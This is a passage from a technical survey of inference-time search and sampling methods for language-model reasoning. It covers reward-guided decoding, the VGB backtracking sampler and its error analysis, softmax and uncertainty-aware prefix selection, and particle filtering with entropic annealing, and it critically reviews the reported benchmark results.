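| Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-64 | 44.2% | 86.0% | 8.11 |

ARGS improved accuracy on both question sets by 7 to 8 points with the larger pair. With the smaller pair, it lowered accuracy on the harder set by about 2 points, roughly twice the variation between runs. The same reward model improved results when it was used to choose among 64 finished answers, which suggests that its scores for unfinished answers were misleading.

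In the *SyRuP* experiments, all methods learned from the same preference data, and ARGS changed the three base models' average grades by only −0.06, 0.05 and 0.09. Best-of-4 did better than ARGS with all three. DeAL, a related method that adds eight tokens of lookahead, beat ARGS by 0.18 with the smallest base model and by 0.02 with the other two. It took more than three times as long as ARGS.

Token-level guidance with a full-sized reward model also takes a lot of computing time. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, Lin and Zhang measured 1,455 minutes for ARGS and 1,293 minutes for best-of-64, which was also slightly more accurate. *SyRuP* avoids most of the scoring computation by using a small network that takes the base model's internal representations as input and adds about 4 percent to the decoding time. Lin and Zhang's method intervenes only at tokens where the base model is uncertain.

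## How small value errors accumulate over long outputs, and how backtracking helps

Token-level guidance calls its scorer at every token, so small scoring errors can add up to a large distortion over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how fast these errors accumulate and proposes a sampler that can erase tokens as well as add them.

### The distribution that guidance aims for

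Rohatgi and colleagues treat guidance as sampling rather than as a hunt for the highest score. The aim is to produce each finished answer y with probability

π*(y) ∝ p(y) · τ(y)

where p(y) is the base model's probability and τ(y) is a reward factor of zero or more. If τ is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the target is the base model's own distribution over correct answers. If τ = exp(w · r), with reward r and guidance weight w, it is the whole-response solution from the previous section.

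The true value of a prefix s, V(s) = E[τ(y) | s], is the average reward factor when the base model completes s. A program that picks each token z in proportion to p(z | s) · V(s, z) samples exactly from the target distribution. These products sum to V(s) over all tokens, so the program picks z with probability p(z | s) · V(s, z) / V(s). When we multiply these probabilities along an answer y, the value in each numerator cancels the denominator of the next step, leaving p(y) · τ(y) divided by a constant.

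### A 10 percent error

This cancellation fails when the values are slightly wrong. Suppose the base model writes a, b or c with equal probability at each position, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no c. The target then uses a and b equally often. Suppose also that the scorer overrates every prefix ending in a by 10 percent and is otherwise exact. Guided sampling still avoids c, but picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 percent.

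| Length | Expected number of a's in the target | Expected number with guidance | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. The excess of a's grows in proportion to length, while random variation grows only with the square root of length. The bias is therefore hard to see at 100 tokens, but by 10,000 it is almost five standard deviations and the two distributions barely overlap. The probabilities of single answers can be further off. The string of all a's is already about 105 times too likely at 100 tokens.

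All these outputs are still acceptable, so the errors in this example distort the distribution without reducing quality. They build up because the scores are inconsistent. After a prefix ending in b, the average score of the possible next prefixes is 5 percent higher than the score of the current prefix.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not accumulate if the value estimates are the exact values for some other reward. The output's error then comes only from the error in that reward. Estimates computed as a ratio between two language models' probabilities always meet this condition, but estimates from a network trained to predict success rates are not guaranteed to. They suggest this is why ratio-based value functions have seemed better at guiding individual tokens.

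### A value that arrives one token late

A delay in the scores can remove the guidance entirely. Suppose the tokens are 0 and 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and the guidance weight is set so that the target distribution picks 1 with 73 percent probability. A delayed scorer gives each prefix the value of the prefix one token shorter. Its estimates are always within a factor of two of the truth, but it gives every next token the same score, so the program follows the base model and writes 1 only half the time.

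The delayed scores are still useful because they show whether the previous token was a good choice. But a program that only moves forward gets them too late to change that token.

### Beam search can fail with exact values

Beam search can go wrong even when the scorer makes no errors. In this case from Rohatgi and colleagues, with the length set to 20, the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability:

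- An answer that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512.
- An answer that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, and nothing otherwise.

A prefix that starts with 1 has a value of 1/512, while one that starts with 0 has a value of 1/1,024 for the first ten tokens, since one continuation in 1,024 succeeds. By the tenth token, 512 prefixes start with 1, and each has a higher value than every prefix that starts with 0. A beam of width 512 or less therefore drops every path to the full reward and returns an answer worth 1/512. Sampling from the target, with the reward itself as τ, earns the full reward a third of the time. At length 40, even a beam of width 524,288 misses the full reward.

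As in Monte Carlo tree search, an average over continuations can hide a rare good one. If the scorer returned the highest reachable reward instead of the average, a beam of width 1 would be enough. But developers cannot estimate that maximum by averaging sampled completions.

The counterexample depends on graded rewards. If answers are either right or wrong, an exact value is above zero whenever a correct continuation exists. A beam of width 1 that considers every possible next token would then always reach a correct answer. Beam search must therefore have lost accuracy on the mathematics problems in earlier sections for other reasons, such as scoring errors or good steps that the base model did not propose.

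### A random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues' sampler, VGB, changes forward-only guidance by adding one possible move, back to the previous prefix. With V̂ for the estimated value, it works as follows:

1. Start at the prompt.
2. Give each possible next token z the weight p(z | s) · V̂(s, z), as in forward-only guidance.
3. Give the move that erases the last token the weight V̂(s).
4. Stay in place with probability one half. Otherwise, make one of the moves, chosen in proportion to the weights.
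5. After a fixed number of steps, return the text if it is a finished answer. If it isn't, start again.

When VGB reaches a finished answer, it uses the exact reward factor if it has one, and it can only move back. VGB generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counting into accurate sampling.

The coat tree from the first section shows how the backward move corrects an error. Suppose a program can check final answers exactly, so the target gives the two correct answers, B1 and C2, equal probability. The scorer correctly rates A at 0 and B at 1/3, but rates C at 2/3, twice its true value.

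| Method | Returns B1 | Returns C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | 50% |
| Forward-only guidance | 33% | 67% |
| VGB, after many steps | 50% | 50% |
| VGB, stopped at the first finished answer | 43% | 57% |

Both methods enter C from the prompt twice as often as they enter B. In VGB, however, the inflated score also makes the walk more likely to go back from C. Two thirds of its moves from C go back, compared with half of its moves from B. In the long run, the walk spends equal time at B1 and C2.

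The same holds in any tree. The link between a prefix and its extension s′ has weight p(s′) · V̂(s′), which governs moves in both directions, so an inflated score makes the walk more likely to move to s′ and more likely to backtrack from it. The time the walk spends at any point is proportional to the total weight of the links there. A finished answer y has only one link, with weight p(y) · τ(y), so its share among finished answers matches the target exactly. Errors at intermediate prefixes change how long the walk spends at unfinished prefixes, but not the proportions of finished answers.

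VGB does not protect against errors in the final reward. If a learned reward model supplies τ, VGB samples correctly from a target that contains the reward model's mistakes. In the previous section's three-token example, it would still return the overrated token 64 percent of the time at a guidance weight of 4.

### What the guarantee requires and costs

With exact values, the weight of going back equals the total weight of going forward. The walk is therefore equally likely to move back or forward, so it needs about H² moves to get H tokens from the start.

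Rohatgi and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the final reward is exact and that the value estimate at every prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Under these assumptions, the distribution of finished answers can be made as close to the target distribution as desired, even if ε is large. The number of steps grows as H²(1 + ε)⁴, apart from logarithmic factors.

The walk may be at an unfinished prefix when it stops. The theorem guarantees a finished answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so with restarts the total computation grows roughly as H³. Making the walk stay longer at finished answers brings the growth back to H², which the team thinks may be a fundamental limit for algorithms of this kind.

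Backtracking takes far less work than sampling complete answers and discarding the bad ones. In the three-letter example, a sampled 100-token answer avoids c about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts, whereas H² is 10,000. But for a 10,000-token reasoning text, H² is 100 million. Using paragraphs as moves would shorten the walk, but each move would require much more text.

The condition on the estimates is also strict, since a prefix must score exactly zero if it has no chance of success, and only then. A second theorem requires only that V̂/V and V/V̂ each average at most 1 + ε over the prefixes of answers drawn from the target, and it needs no exact final reward. However, the number of steps grows as H⁵, and the guarantee is much weaker. With H = 100 and ε = 0.1, answers making up 90 percent of the target are each guaranteed to appear at least 1/58,000 as often as they do in the target. A program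 that can check answers can draw repeatedly from VGB and keep a correct one.

Standard training may not meet even the average condition. Monte Carlo labels make a scorer accurate on text that the base model usually writes, but the answers that matter may be rare in that text. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where the scorer's average relative error on such text is at most about one in a million at length 40. Without an exact final check, no algorithm can use this scorer to reliably find an answer that should appear at least half the time.

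### Tests on brackets and short programs

The most detailed experiment uses strings of 32 round and square brackets that must close in the right order. The team trained a small language model mostly on square brackets, then had it complete a string that began with 16 round ones. Each method produced 3,000 completions, guided by a learned value function with no exact check at the end. "Best of k tokens" means sampling k tokens at each position and keeping the one with the highest score.

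| Method | Steps per answer | Correct | Distinct correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Forward-only guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 2 tokens | 34 | 38.1% | 109 |
| Best of 4 tokens | 68 | 86.8% | 79 |
| Best of 8 tokens | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 16 tokens | 272 | 96.4% | 3 |
| Best of 32 tokens | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

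Backtracking with VGB raised accuracy by 35 points over forward-only guidance. Picking the best of 8 candidate tokens was even more accurate and took about a third as many steps as VGB, but it kept returning the same few answers, while VGB's answers were more varied.

With more than eight candidates per token, accuracy fell by about 5 points, and at 32 candidates every correct answer was the same string. The rise and fall in accuracy resembles overoptimization, but we would need the answers' proxy scores to be sure.

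The step counts don't fully measure the computation required, because with a vocabulary of eight tokens, one VGB step can require scoring eight possible extensions. The momentum version keeps track of whether it is adding or removing tokens and tends to continue in the same direction, which cut the number of steps by 80 percent.

The team also tested 12 starting strings that the base model completed correctly 1 to 10 percent of the time, this time with an exact final check. They compared where opening brackets appeared with where they should appear under the target. VGB had a lower error than forward-only guidance on all 12 strings, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. The momentum version was faster but did no better than forward-only guidance on this measure.

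Sampling whole answers from the base model until one passed the check would have matched the target exactly, and it took about 600 steps on average, compared with about 420 for VGB. At this length, backtracking reduces the number of steps only modestly.

In a task closer to ordinary use, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a valid test case for a short Python function. Both methods used an exact final check, so the team compared the distributions of valid answers. VGB reduced the error in the lengths of the test cases from 92 to 70, a difference of about two combined standard errors. The object types in the test cases and the share of distinct answers were about the same for both methods.

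In another experiment, VGB's accuracy advantage on this task disappeared when the value function used only the base model's internal representation of the latest token, instead of an average over all tokens so far. Backtracking needs a scorer that can detect earlier mistakes. On the bracket task, the scores did drop soon after a mistake, well before the end of the string.

VGB can also work without a trained scorer. The team asked the same model for a sentence without the letter "e" and estimated each prefix's value from the number of tokens left and whether an "e" had already appeared. Forward-only guidance blocks each forbidden token as it comes up, and one of its sentences contained the misspelling "hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from forward-only guidance across a broad range of settings.

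All of these outputs are short, and both VGB versions stop at the first finished answer instead of running for the number of steps in the theorem. In the coat example, stopping early removes only part of the bias. The experiments therefore support backtracking as a practical method more than they test the theorem's guarantee.

### Erasing any token

VGB can erase only the latest token, so correcting an early mistake means deleting everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this limit by using models that can fill in masked positions in any order. Its walk can fill or mask any position and is more likely to mask tokens whose removal raises the estimated value.

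In repairing a faulty bracket string, the new method succeeded 99.4 percent of the time and averaged 30 moves, while the original VGB succeeded 25.6 percent of the time and averaged 128. Adding momentum to the original raised its success rate to 80.9 percent.

Jeon and colleagues compared methods for generating molecules, DNA and proteins from scratch, using a budget matched to best-of-16. A molecule or DNA sequence counted as a success if it scored higher than 95 percent of the base model's outputs, and a protein counted if it closely matched a required structure.

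| Method | Sudoku | Molecules | DNA | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.9% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| Best-of-16 | 99.3% | 41.0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Forward-only guidance | 86.9% | 39.1% | 5.8% | 15.0% |
| Backtracking | 92.0% | 61.3% | 41.1% | 62.0% |
| Backtracking with momentum | 100% | 90.6% | 70.5% | 82.0% |

Forward-only guidance did worse on Sudoku than no guidance. Its scorer checked only whether a partial grid already broke a rule, and many grids that pass this check have no solution. Backtracking beat forward-only guidance on all four tasks, but without momentum it lost to best-of-16 on three of them.

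In each task, the final reward and the measure of success are based on the same criterion, so the experiments cannot show whether the method exploits errors in the final reward. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) extends the approach to images and robot planning, and its guarantee also depends on an exact final reward.

Neither Rohatgi and colleagues nor these two successors test their samplers on standard mathematics problems. Jeon and colleagues name GSM8K, MATH-500 and the programming benchmark SWE-bench as future goals. They identify the resources needed to train good scorers for long texts and large vocabularies as a key limitation.

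### How much backtracking a search needs

Backtracking can also help find one correct answer quickly, rather than sample from a distribution. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies programs that can resume from any earlier prefix. On long answers, resuming this way can save exponentially many steps compared with sampling complete answers, for the same reason that stepwise search can.

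A program with exact estimates of the remaining work provably needs very little backtracking. It keeps one prefix and samples a next step, which it accepts if the new prefix is closer to the goal and otherwise discards before trying again. If the estimates contain independent random noise, the program can average repeated estimates and still finish in a reasonable time.

Systematic errors are much more harmful. Azarmehr and colleagues construct a tree in which every estimate of the remaining work is within a fixed percentage of the truth, yet any program needs exponentially many steps. This is consistent with VGB's guarantee, which assumes that the scorer gives hopeless prefixes a value of zero, because wrong branches near the start of this tree look as promising as the right one.

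Their experiments therefore use a more forgiving method, which can return to any earlier prefix but favors those with better scores. With GPT-4 as both writer and scorer, it solved 81 of 100 Game of 24 puzzles, in which four numbers must combine to make 24. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method similar to beam search, solved 74 and used about a quarter more tokens. On 20 small crosswords, the new method solved three and a shortened version of Tree of Thoughts solved one. The samples are small, and the Game of 24 result counts a puzzle as solved if either of two runs succeeded.

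Models can also learn to backtrack within their own reasoning. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that a model trained only to imitate the shortest correct solutions does not learn to backtrack. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct outcomes and penalizes length does teach backtracking, because the model practises recovering from wrong branches. Another model can then learn it by imitating the reasoning this training produces.

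## Choosing prefixes by sampling instead of by rank

Backtracking protects against scoring errors by letting a program undo a bad choice. Sampling prefixes is another protection. Beam search keeps the b prefixes with the highest scores and discards the next one, even if it scores only 0.001 lower. The methods in this section keep each prefix with a probability that grows with its score, so a single ranking error need not eliminate every good path.

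Sampling sometimes drops a good prefix that the scorer ranked correctly. If the only good path has a 90 percent chance of surviving each round, it has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten rounds. Sampling therefore helps only if strict ranking would lose more good paths than sampling does.

### Softmax selection

The simplest version leaves the scorer unchanged and replaces the ranking with a random draw. Prefix i, with score vᵢ, is drawn with probability

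P(i) = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

where T is a temperature. A low temperature comes close to always picking the highest score, and a high one comes close to picking at random. In the coat tree from the first section, suppose a program keeps one first step, expands it fully and returns the highest-scoring answer. Only B then leads to the correct answer.

| Rule | Keeps A (0.70) | Keeps B (0.60) | Keeps C (0.30) |
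|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.1 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| T = 1 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| T = 10 | 34% | 34% | 33% |

Ranking always fails here because the scorer rates A slightly higher than B. Sampling succeeds 27 percent of the time at T = 0.1 and 35 percent of the time at T = 1.

Yu and colleagues tried this rule in their study of the scaling flaw, where search falls behind repeated sampling as the number of answers grows. They used DeepSeekMath 7B as the base model and kept eight of 64 candidates in each round. For rounds with at least one valid prefix among the candidates, the table shows how much more often, in percentage points, this rule kept at least one than always keeping the top eight did.

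| Problems | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH | 2.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH level 4, left out of training | 8.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| MATH level 5, left out of training | 5.3 | 10.3 | 11.2 |

Sampling helped in every case, especially on problems unlike the training data. Higher temperatures also helped more on MATH than on GSM8K, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the value model being less reliable on MATH.

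The last column of the table is surprising because an almost random choice kept a valid prefix more often than the value model's ranking did. The value model estimates a probability, so its scores should lie between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 10, a prefix with a score of 1 is then only about 11 percent more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0.

This is partly because the measure rewards variety, since a round succeeds if just one of the eight survivors is valid. If 16 of the 64 candidates are valid, a random eight will include at least one of them 91 percent of the time. If only six are valid, the chance is 57 percent. The top eight by score are often siblings with nearly the same text, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

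The result doesn't support choosing prefixes purely at random, because doing so in every round would make each finished answer only as likely to be correct as an ordinary sample from the base model. The answers would also be less varied because they share ancestors. Yu and colleagues evaluated each selection round separately and did not measure how many problems a complete search would solve with this rule. The gains are good evidence that strict ranking discards too much, but they don't show which temperature would work best in a full search.

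### Sampling from an uncertain value model

Softmax selection adds the same amount of randomness to every score, including those the value model estimates well. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, propose more randomness where the value model has seen little similar text. Their model produces a range of values for each prefix instead of a single one:

v = m(x) + ζ₁u₁(x) + … + ζ₁₀u₁₀(x)

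Here x is the language model's internal representation of the prefix, and m(x) is the ordinary value estimate. Each of the ten terms uᵢ(x) is the sum of a random part, fixed before training, and a trainable part. The ζs are random numbers drawn at inference. Redrawing them gives a new value for the same prefix without running the language model again.

In training, the model makes two predictions for each component, one with ζᵢ = 1 and one with ζᵢ = −1, while the other ζs are zero. The loss is the average squared error against the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Expanding the squares gives

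½[(m + uᵢ − y)² + (m − uᵢ − y)²] = (m − y)² + uᵢ²

The first term trains the ordinary estimate. The second pushes uᵢ towards zero, so the trainable part learns to cancel the random part on the training text. The values therefore barely change from draw to draw for familiar prefixes but vary widely for unfamiliar ones.

But the spread is only a rough guide to unfamiliarity. Both parts of uᵢ are linear functions of x, so the trainable part could in principle cancel the random part for every input. The method relies on training to leave some of the random part in place for features that rarely occur in the data. The team trained for one pass through the data.

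To choose b of K candidates, the search uses a procedure called group Thompson sampling:

1. Draw one set of ζs and use it to compute a value for every candidate.
2. Keep the candidate with the highest value.
3. Draw a new set and again take the highest. If the search has already kept that candidate, draw again.
4. After a fixed number of failed attempts, pick one of the remaining candidates at random.
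5. Stop when b candidates have been kept.

A candidate's chance of selection thus depends on how often it comes out on top. Suppose one prefix has an estimate of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has an estimate of 0.60. If the second has the same small standard deviation, it wins about one draw in 5,000. If its standard deviation is 0.20, it wins 31 percent of draws. (Both figures assume that the two values vary independently and follow normal distributions.)

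Using the same ζs for all candidates in a draw also limits the advantage of near-duplicates. Prefixes with almost the same representation have sampled values that rise or fall together, so twenty rewordings of one idea do not get twenty separate chances to receive a high value by chance.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Mistral 7B. They obtained the ordinary value model by setting every ζ in the trained model to zero, so the comparison isolates the effect of the selection rule. The table shows coverage in percent, averaged over three runs.

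| Method | 1 answer | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9 | 84.7 | 90.8 |
| Search with the ordinary value model | 75.4 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Search with the uncertain value model | 67.8 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

With eight answers, the new method outperformed both ordinary search and repeated sampling. With 16 answers, it closed nearly all of the 5-point gap between them. With 16 surviving prefixes and between 32 and 256 candidates per round, it outperformed ordinary search by up to 5.5 points.

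With a single answer, sampling scored 7.6 points lower than ordinary search. In that case the search keeps only one prefix per round, so no other prefix can make up for an unlucky draw. A user who wants one answer from a narrow search would therefore be better off with strict ranking.

At 16 answers, repeated sampling did just as well as the search and needed about an eighth as much text, because the search writes eight candidates for each prefix it keeps. This result therefore doesn't support using search either. The experiment measured coverage, so it also doesn't show whether a program could pick out the correct answer.

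Favouring uncertain prefixes is sensible if the value model tends to underrate good ones. Sampling can favour uncertain prefixes strongly. Suppose 63 candidates have estimates of 0.60 and standard deviations of 0.02, and one unfamiliar candidate has an estimate of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If the values are sampled independently, the unfamiliar candidate has the highest sampled value in about 23 percent of draws, although its estimate is the lowest.

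Sampling prefixes would be harmful if unfamiliar prefixes were usually bad and overrated. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes how larger budgets lead a search to unfamiliar prefixes with spuriously high scores. It proposes using a separate model of the process reward model's uncertainty, instead of relying on the reward model's scores alone.

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) estimates uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the scorer several times with different parts randomly switched off and measures how much the score changes. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then allocates compute during the search. The paper also proves, within its theoretical framework, that the accumulated loss from imperfect choices grows linearly in standard search but can grow more slowly with an uncertainty-aware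 strategy.

### Particle filtering

Softmax selection and group Thompson sampling operate within beam search, which generates many candidates and discards most of them. Particle filtering instead keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called particles, and makes more copies of the better ones. Statisticians developed the method to track hidden quantities from noisy measurements. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj et al., 2025) applies it to reasoning, using a PRM's scores as the measurements.

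Each round has three operations:

1. **Propagate:** the base model adds one step to every particle.
2. **Weight:** the PRM scores each extended particle, and the program turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. **Resample:** the program draws a new set of particles of the same size according to these probabilities. It can draw the same particle more than once, so some are copied and others disappear.

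Identical copies separate in the next round, because the base model samples a new step for each one. The rounds continue until all the solutions end.

The table follows four particles through one round. For simplicity, their resampling probabilities are proportional to their scores.

| Particle | Score | Resampling probability | Expected copies | Chance of disappearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.8 | 40% | 1.6 | 13% |
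| P2 | 0.6 | 30% | 1.2 | 24% |
| P3 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.8 | 41% |
| P4 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.4 | 66% |

A beam search that kept two of these prefixes would always drop P3 and P4. The filter keeps P3 more than half the time and P4 about a third of the time, but it also drops the highest-scoring particle in about one round out of eight.

Puri and colleagues use the softmax formula with a temperature of 1. If they apply it directly to scores between 0 and 1, it favors high-scoring prefixes less strongly than the rule in the table does, and P4's probability is 18 percent instead of 10.

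Particle filtering also has a computational advantage because the base model generates only one step per particle in each round. N particles therefore need about as much generated text as N complete answers. Unlike best-of-n, however, the filter calls the scorer after every step.

Puri and colleagues argue that sampling is more robust than search because the highest-scoring answer is especially sensitive to scoring errors. A method that samples from the whole distribution depends less on any one score. They compared the methods on MATH-500 with a budget of 64 generations and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. The table gives percent accuracy.

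| Base model | One answer | Weighted best-of-n | Diverse tree search | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The filter scored highest with all four base models. It beat diverse tree search by 7 to 9 points with the Llama models but by only about 2 points with the Qwen models, where each result has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With each base model, it solved one or two more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems than diverse tree search did.

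The difference in efficiency was larger. Diverse tree search needed a budget of 32 with Llama-3.2-1B and 128 with Llama-3.1-8B to match the filter at a budget of 8. The claim that the filter scales 4 to 16 times faster is based on these ratios.

The comparison leaves out ordinary beam search, the method most similar to particle filtering. Puri and colleagues say they omitted it because earlier work had found diverse tree search better at budgets above 16 and because the available beam search code was slower. The results therefore show that the filter beat a strong search method, but they do not isolate the effect of sampling instead of ranking.

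Results also depended on how the filter used the PRM to score partial answers. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Puri and colleagues compared four methods: using the last step's score, the minimum of the step scores, their product, or a single PRM score for the whole partial answer, given to the PRM as one block. The single-score method improved most as the budget grew.

### Why a filter can collapse onto a few particles

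Random resampling doesn't stop an overrated prefix from taking over, because its advantage counts again in every round. Suppose one of 16 particles and its descendants always score 1.0 while the others score 0.5, and resampling is proportional to the scores. Ignoring chance variation, that particle's descendants make up 12 percent of the particles after one round, 52 percent after four and 94 percent after eight.

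This growth would be excessive even if the scores were accurate success rates. A prefix twice as likely to succeed as each of the others should get twice as much weight in total, which is 12 percent here. Puri and colleagues' preferred option makes this worse by scoring the whole partial answer each time, so a strong or overrated first step can raise the score in every later round. Dividing each score by the previous prefix's score, as the exact guidance rule in the previous section does, would count the advantage only once.

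Chance in the sampling also reduces variety. If all 16 particles always had equal scores and the program drew each new particle independently, any given pair would share the same first step 48 percent of the time after ten further rounds. Splitting the budget among separate filters limits this loss of variety, since particles cannot spread from one filter to another. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, Puri and colleagues found that several filters of 16 particles scaled better than one large filter.

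Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on the original filter, studied the collapse directly in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*. They cut solutions to 128 MATH-500 problems at 1,000 tokens and had the base model complete them to estimate each prefix's chance of success. The PRM's scores were consistently higher than these estimates, and a weaker PRM overrated the prefixes even more.

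Giannone and colleagues describe this as overconfidence, but a PRM that judged every step correctly could also look overconfident in the same test, because a solution can start correctly and still go wrong later. The mismatch is clear evidence against treating PRM scores as probabilities of success, but it doesn't necessarily show that the PRM misjudges the steps.

Collapse requires large differences between particles' scores, so overrating alone doesn't cause it either. If every score were twice the true chance of success, resampling in proportion to the scores would give the same probabilities as using the true chances. More direct evidence comes from AIME problems, where the ordinary filter's resampling probabilities became very unequal early in the search.

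### Measuring and slowing the collapse

The usual measure of collapse is the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the resampling probability of particle i. If N particles have equal probabilities, the ESS is N. If one has all the probability, it is 1. The four particles in the earlier table have an ESS of 3.3. With probabilities of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, an example from Giannone and colleagues, it is only 1.08, so the next round would consist almost entirely of copies of the first particle.

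Their remedy, entropic annealing, flattens the probabilities when the ESS falls to half the number of particles or less. It raises each score to the power 1/T before resampling, with the temperature

T = (N / ESS) · (1 − t / t_max)

where t is the current step and t_max the total number of steps. The temperature never goes below 1, the setting for ordinary resampling. A more severe collapse leads to a higher temperature, and the correction weakens as the solution progresses and the scores become more informative. Giannone and colleagues use it only in the first half of the search. Applied to the collapsed example at different times, it gives:

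| Progress through the search | Temperature | Probability of the leading particle | ESS after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.7 | 52% | 2.9 |
| One quarter | 2.8 | 61% | 2.3 |
| One half | 1.8 | 77% | 1.6 |

Annealing gives the other particles time to reach higher scores, but it provides no test of whether the leading particle deserves its score. If the scorer still overrates the same line of reasoning in the second half, that line takes over later instead.

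The annealed filter also uses systematic resampling, which replaces N independent draws with N evenly spaced points with one random starting position. Every particle with a probability of at least 1/N survives. In the four-particle table, P1 and P2 would always survive, and P3's chance of disappearing would fall from 41 to 20 percent. With equal scores, every particle gets exactly one copy, so chance alone no longer reduces variety.

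Look-ahead modulation is an optional addition in which the base model writes one more step for each particle before resampling. The program multiplies each particle's probability by the PRM's score for the extended text, rescales the results and discards the extra step. This favours particles that score well with the extra step included, although a single random step can be misleading.

### How much annealing helps

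Giannone and colleagues tested the filter on 128 random problems from each of several mathematics datasets. The table gives percent accuracy for two base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MATH-500 and the harder DeepMath.

| Method | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, DeepMath | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 57.8 | 20.3 | 68.0 | 32.0 |
| Beam search | 62.5 | 21.1 | 66.4 | 32.0 |
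| Particle filter | 60.2 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 34.4 |
| Annealed filter | 66.4 | 25.0 | 71.1 | 35.9 |

The largest gain over the ordinary filter, from 60.2 to 66.4 percent, is eight problems out of 128. Each result has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain could be chance. (An appendix gives margins of about 1.5 points, which would fit a test of 1,000 problems.) The ordinary filter scored about 2 points below beam search with the smaller model, a difference that is also well within the noise.

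The consistency of the results is more persuasive. Across both base models and four problem sets, the annealed filter beat the ordinary one in six of eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. But the published algorithms also differ in how they resample. The ordinary filter draws its particles independently, while the annealed one uses systematic resampling, so some of the improvement may come from that change rather than from annealing.

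The team tested four base models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, using 2 to 32 particles and averaging over five runs. They conclude that annealing helps most at small budgets, but their results suggest that it helps more at large ones. In averages weighted toward large budgets, the annealed filter led in all eight combinations of base model and year, by 0.1 to 8.4 points. In averages weighted toward small budgets, it trailed in four of the eight. This makes sense because a filter with two particles has little variety to preserve.

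The two largest leads also need checking, because the annealed filter's published accuracies are the same at all five budgets even though the leads come from different base models and different years. One set may be a copying error.

The annealed filter's advantage seems to come partly from longer answers. The ordinary filter tended to settle on short solutions, while the annealed one produced both short and much longer ones. With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025 and a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer, the annealed filter scored 18.9 percent and the ordinary one 20.0. With a limit of about 12,000 tokens, the annealed filter scored 38.9 percent, the ordinary one 26.6, and best-of-n 28.8.

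These figures are for the model with its built-in long reasoning off. With reasoning on and a limit of about 32,000 tokens, a single answer scored 35.5 percent and best-of-n scored 41.1 percent. The annealed filter thus brought the model without reasoning to about the level it reaches with reasoning. The comparison doesn't show whether the filter would improve a model that already reasons at length.

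Look-ahead modulation raised the annealed filter's average accuracy on AIME by another 0.6 to 2.2 points with the two Qwen3 models. This is a small effect, less than the 3.3 points that a single AIME problem is worth. The filter used look-ahead in only 10 to 12 percent of steps, so the extra computation was also modest.

The whole procedure is slower than best-of-n with the same number of answers. With 32 particles and the 1.5B model, the ordinary filter took 1.7 times as long as best-of-32 on AIME 2024, the annealed filter 2.3 times, and the version with look-ahead 2.6 times. At equal running time, best-of-n would therefore get more than twice as many samples as the whole procedure.

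Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce the harm from overconfident scores but cannot correct a scorer that is consistently wrong. In their experiments, scores from the same PRM are used to guide the filter and to select the final answer, so an overrated answer can still be chosen even if sampling has kept a correct one in the pool.

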